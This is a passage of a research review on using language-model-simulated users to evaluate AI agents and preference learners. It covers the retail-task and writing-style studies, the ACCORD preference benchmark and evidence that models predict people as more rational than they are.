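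Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks from the same benchmark. On tasks where an agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. With only five attempts per task, some of this difference is luck, but probably not all of it. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap between simulated and human success rates of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67%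 to 76%.

### Learning a writing style from edits

Unlike the learners in these customer-service tests, which had to complete a task, the learner in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) had to infer preferences. GPT-4o summarised a short article, and the user edited the summary to suit an audience, such as busy managers or young children watching television. The next summary was supposed to need less editing.

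The researchers compared two ways of learning from the edits with a baseline that did not learn from them. One method put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries into the prompt. The other kept a written list of inferred preferences and revised it after each edit. The score was the similarity between the system's summary and the edited version, so a summary that needed no changes received the highest score.

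When GPT-4o also simulated the user, both methods beat the baseline after a single edit, then stopped improving for the rest of the 20 articles. With people, who edited ten summaries each, the method that used past examples showed no significant improvement. The method that kept a list did improve, but the researchers distrust this result because the eight people in that group seem to have just deleted sentences. They also suspect that slow loading discouraged the more conscientious participants. They conclude that neither method helped.

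The simulated edits were easier to learn from because they were more extreme and more consistent. For the children's audience, the simulated users' finished summaries used simpler language and averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. People often just cut text. GPT-4o also played both user and learner in the simulation, so the learner only had to reproduce its own way of writing for children. As a user, GPT-4o was already fairly satisfied with the summaries for managers before any training, which fits this explanation.

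The human experiment is too small to show that the methods don't work. Of the 64 people who finished it, the researchers excluded those who had rushed or left the first summary unchanged, which left 30 people, with between eight and 13 for each method. People might also have made few changes because the summary was good or because they were lazy, and the score can't distinguish the two. The differences between the edited texts are stronger evidence, and they show that people gave the learner a harder problem than GPT-4o did.

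### Preferences that emerge or give way

People often don't state all their preferences at the start, and they change some of them when they learn what is available. *ACCORD* (2026) simulates users who behave this way. An AI agent has to buy a product or book a trip for a user played by GPT-5.1, whose prompt includes a list of preferences and rules about when to reveal them. The table shows the four kinds of preference and how well the strongest agent tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied them when it completed the task. A score of 1 is perfect.

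| Preference | Example | When the user reveals it | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A shoe size | When the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A king-size bed, if possible | Admits flexibility once the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | A flavour that is out of stock | Offers a second choice once the agent says the first is unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
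| Triggered | A feature the user hadn't thought of | When the agent mentions that feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score highest partly because the agent gets some credit even if it doesn't satisfy them. Triggered preferences are hard because the agent can discover them only by mentioning the right feature, not by asking what the user wants. Each agent satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios.

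*ACCORD* combines the two kinds of simulated user. A language model writes the user's side of the conversation, but in the travel tasks a fixed formula scores the bookings against the list of preferences. The researchers therefore know the reward exactly, even though they don't fully control the conversation. Preferences that "emerge" are on the list from the start, and the agent loses points for missing them even if the user never discovered them.

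The researchers checked the simulated user with eight unit tests, each covering one behaviour. One test checks whether the user objects to an option that conflicts with a preference they have already stated. Another checks whether they wait to offer a second choice until the agent has said that the first is unavailable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies. As the simulated user, GPT-5.1 passed 97% of the tests in shopping and 92% in travel. It passed every applicable test in 94% of its shopping replies and 83% of its travel replies. If errors were independent, a travel conversation with five replies would be free of errors about 39% of the time.

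The simulated user's weakest result in shopping was on triggered preferences. When the agent mentioned the right feature, the simulated user revealed the preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. Simulator errors may therefore explain some of the agents' failures on these preferences, but they can't explain most of the failures behind a score as low as 0.23. The simulated user also sometimes offered a second choice too early, which made the agent's job easier.

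Unit tests can detect when a simulated user breaks its own rules, but they can't show that people follow those rules. The researchers also warn that better scores may not mean more satisfied users.

### Language models expect people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) tested how well models predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, as a participant would, its choices were almost as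 rational as its predictions. Its predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked what monkeys would do.

The study also tested the reverse problem, inferring preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian learner that assumes logit choice, and at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are, so a human reviewer may find a model's inference about someone else convincing even when it is wrong.

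Newer models choose even more consistently by average payoff. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini took a gamble 83% of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount and 54% when it was worth less. GPT-5.2 did so 99% and 3% of the time. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the best average payoff at 0.86 or more, compared with only 0.14 for people. The researchers used variations on just three pairs of gambles and think these brought out people's departures from choosing by average payoff, so people are probably more rational than this in general. Both studies tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't.

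Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. The large models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) are older than the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study.

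A simulated user can also make human-like choices for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was routine. According to a theory of human choice, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. But the models' estimated sensitivities to price and quality both changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. A learner that inferred weights from these simulated choices could therefore be wrong about how people's weights change, even though the choices moved in the right direction. This comparison depends on the theory being right about people, since the study had no human participants.

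### How this bias affects the learner

A simulated user that is too rational behaves like a logit chooser with too high a β. Suppose one option's reward is 1 higher than another's. A person with a β of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, while a simulated user with a β of 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The person makes five such choices without a mistake 21% of the time, and the simulated user does so 97% of the time. A learner that can't cope with mistakes would pass the simulated test and fail with most people. If researchers used the simulation to set the learner's β, they would also set it too high, which Ghosal and colleagues found does more harm than setting it too low when feedback is scarce.

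If the language model is the learner, the bias makes it interpret people's mistakes as preferences. Suppose a $2 raffle ticket gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a holiday that the buyer values at $1,000, so the ticket is worth $1 on average. People often overweight small chances, and if this buyer treats the chance as 1 in 400, the ticket seems worth $2.50, so they buy it. A learner that assumes the buyer judged the odds correctly will infer that the holiday is worth at least $2,000 to them, and might then recommend it at $1,500.

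The error is hardest to notice when language models play both the user and the learner. A simulated user who judges the odds correctly buys the ticket only if the holiday is worth at least $2,000 to them, so the learner is right every time it infers this from a purchase. The test then shows that the two models are consistent with each other, and the learner's mistake appears only when a person buys a ticket.

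### When a simulation is worth trusting

The best argument for simulation is that it provides a true reward to compare with the inferred one. For instance, researchers could show that a logit learner infers the wrong reward for an optimist only because they had written the optimist's reward themselves. Simulation also lets them change one thing at a time, such as the user's β or what the user can see, whereas real people differ in many ways at once.

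Cost is a fairly weak reason to use simulated users instead of people for a final test. The participants in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so paying all 530 cost about £5,500. Simulation saves far more when a learner needs feedback thousands of times during training, or when researchers have many versions to compare. Gröner and Chiou used their simulation to decide which conditions were worth testing on people, and simulated users don't have to be perfect for this kind of screening.

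The main argument against simulation is that the simulated user may share the learner's assumptions. This can happen without a language model, as when the Bayesian Assistant's assumptions exactly matched its simulated users. If a formula defines the users, researchers can address this by giving them errors, beliefs or options that the learner doesn't expect, as several experiments in the previous section did. If one method beats another only when the learner's assumptions are exactly right, it probably won't do so with people.

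Several checks on users played by language models take little effort. Researchers can use different models for the user and the learner, and repeat the test with several simulated users, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend. They can randomise the order of the options and write unit tests like those in *ACCORD*. To find out whether a simulated user acts on the preferences in its prompt, they can have it make many choices and estimate its weights from them, much as Sun and colleagues did. But if all the available models are too rational or too agreeable, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

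A small human study can show whether the method that did better in simulation also does better with people. Asking participants to make some judgements twice gives a realistic limit on how accurately a model can predict each person's judgements. Researchers can also use people's data to build the simulated user. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to eight earlier judgements by the annotator they were imitating. The best of many set-ups was 9.9 percentage points more accurate at predicting new judgements than a model with no information about the annotator. The annotators' spoken explanations of their judgements helped most, while records of how they had used the interface often made the predictions worse.

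In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on real users' messages from PRISM, rewarding it when another language model had difficulty telling its messages from the real user's. When people were asked to pick the real user's message from a pair, they picked the simulated one 57% of the time. This training could fix the stilted language that Kirk and colleagues found in GPT-4o's messages. It wouldn't necessarily fix the rankings, because it rewarded the model for writing like the user and didn't include a test of whether the model would choose the same options.
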